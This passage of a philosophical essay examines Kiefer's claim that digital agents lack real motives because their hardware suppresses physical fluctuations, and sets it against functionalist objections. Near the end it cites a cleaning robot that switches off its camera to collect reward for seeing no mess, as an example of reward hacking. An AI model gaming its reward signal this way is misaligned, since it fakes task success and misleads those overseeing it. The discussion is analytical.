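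Kiefer's reason is harder to overcome through engineering. Digital hardware suppresses small random fluctuations in its components because they could change a program's ones and zeros and make it fail. Living things, he argues, use such fluctuations to generate their actions. He thinks desire and value require a system whose physical activity *is* its thinking, so that the mind can't outlive the hardware. On his view, a digital agent has no motives of its own, even if its program minimises free energy.

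He finds this partly reassuring because he thinks it creates a tension between real motivation and unlimited growth in a machine's abilities. Digital systems can become more powerful without obvious limit because they can copy knowledge to one another easily and exactly. A mind that is inseparable from its hardware can't be copied this way.

Kiefer's argument is weakest where it moves from fluctuation to value. He treats fire as a pure example of life in a minimal sense, since it sustains itself and grows, whereas Friston's theory excludes flames. Kiefer admits that his account of agency seems at first to exclude nothing, because every physical object fluctuates. He answers that today's AI may contain no self-organising agent at the scale where people think they see intelligence. That would distinguish a chatbot from a dog, but it doesn't explain why fluctuations at the right scale would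 make anything good or bad for the dog.

Functionalists, who hold that a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, would reject the requirement. They can say that if randomness is useful, a program could use random numbers with the same statistical pattern. Kiefer could reply that a simulated fire doesn't burn anything. But a simulated calculator does add, and the two sides disagree about whether feeling is more like burning or adding. Solms sides with the functionalists. Balduzzi places Anil Seth among those who consider metabolism and the sensing of the body's interior fundamental to feeling, which is closer to Kiefer's position. Evidence from people and animals can't easily settle the disagreement, because all the creatures we have good reason to think can feel are alive and also process information in complex ways.

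The answer matters for how we should treat machines, but much less for how dangerous they are. The greenhouse controller kills the seedlings without wanting anything. Kiefer discusses a cleaning robot that switches off its camera because it is rewarded when its sensors register no mess. He expects such "reward hacking" from a system without real motivation. But real motivation doesn't reliably prevent it, since people who take heroin have motives of their own and still get the reward signal without the benefit.
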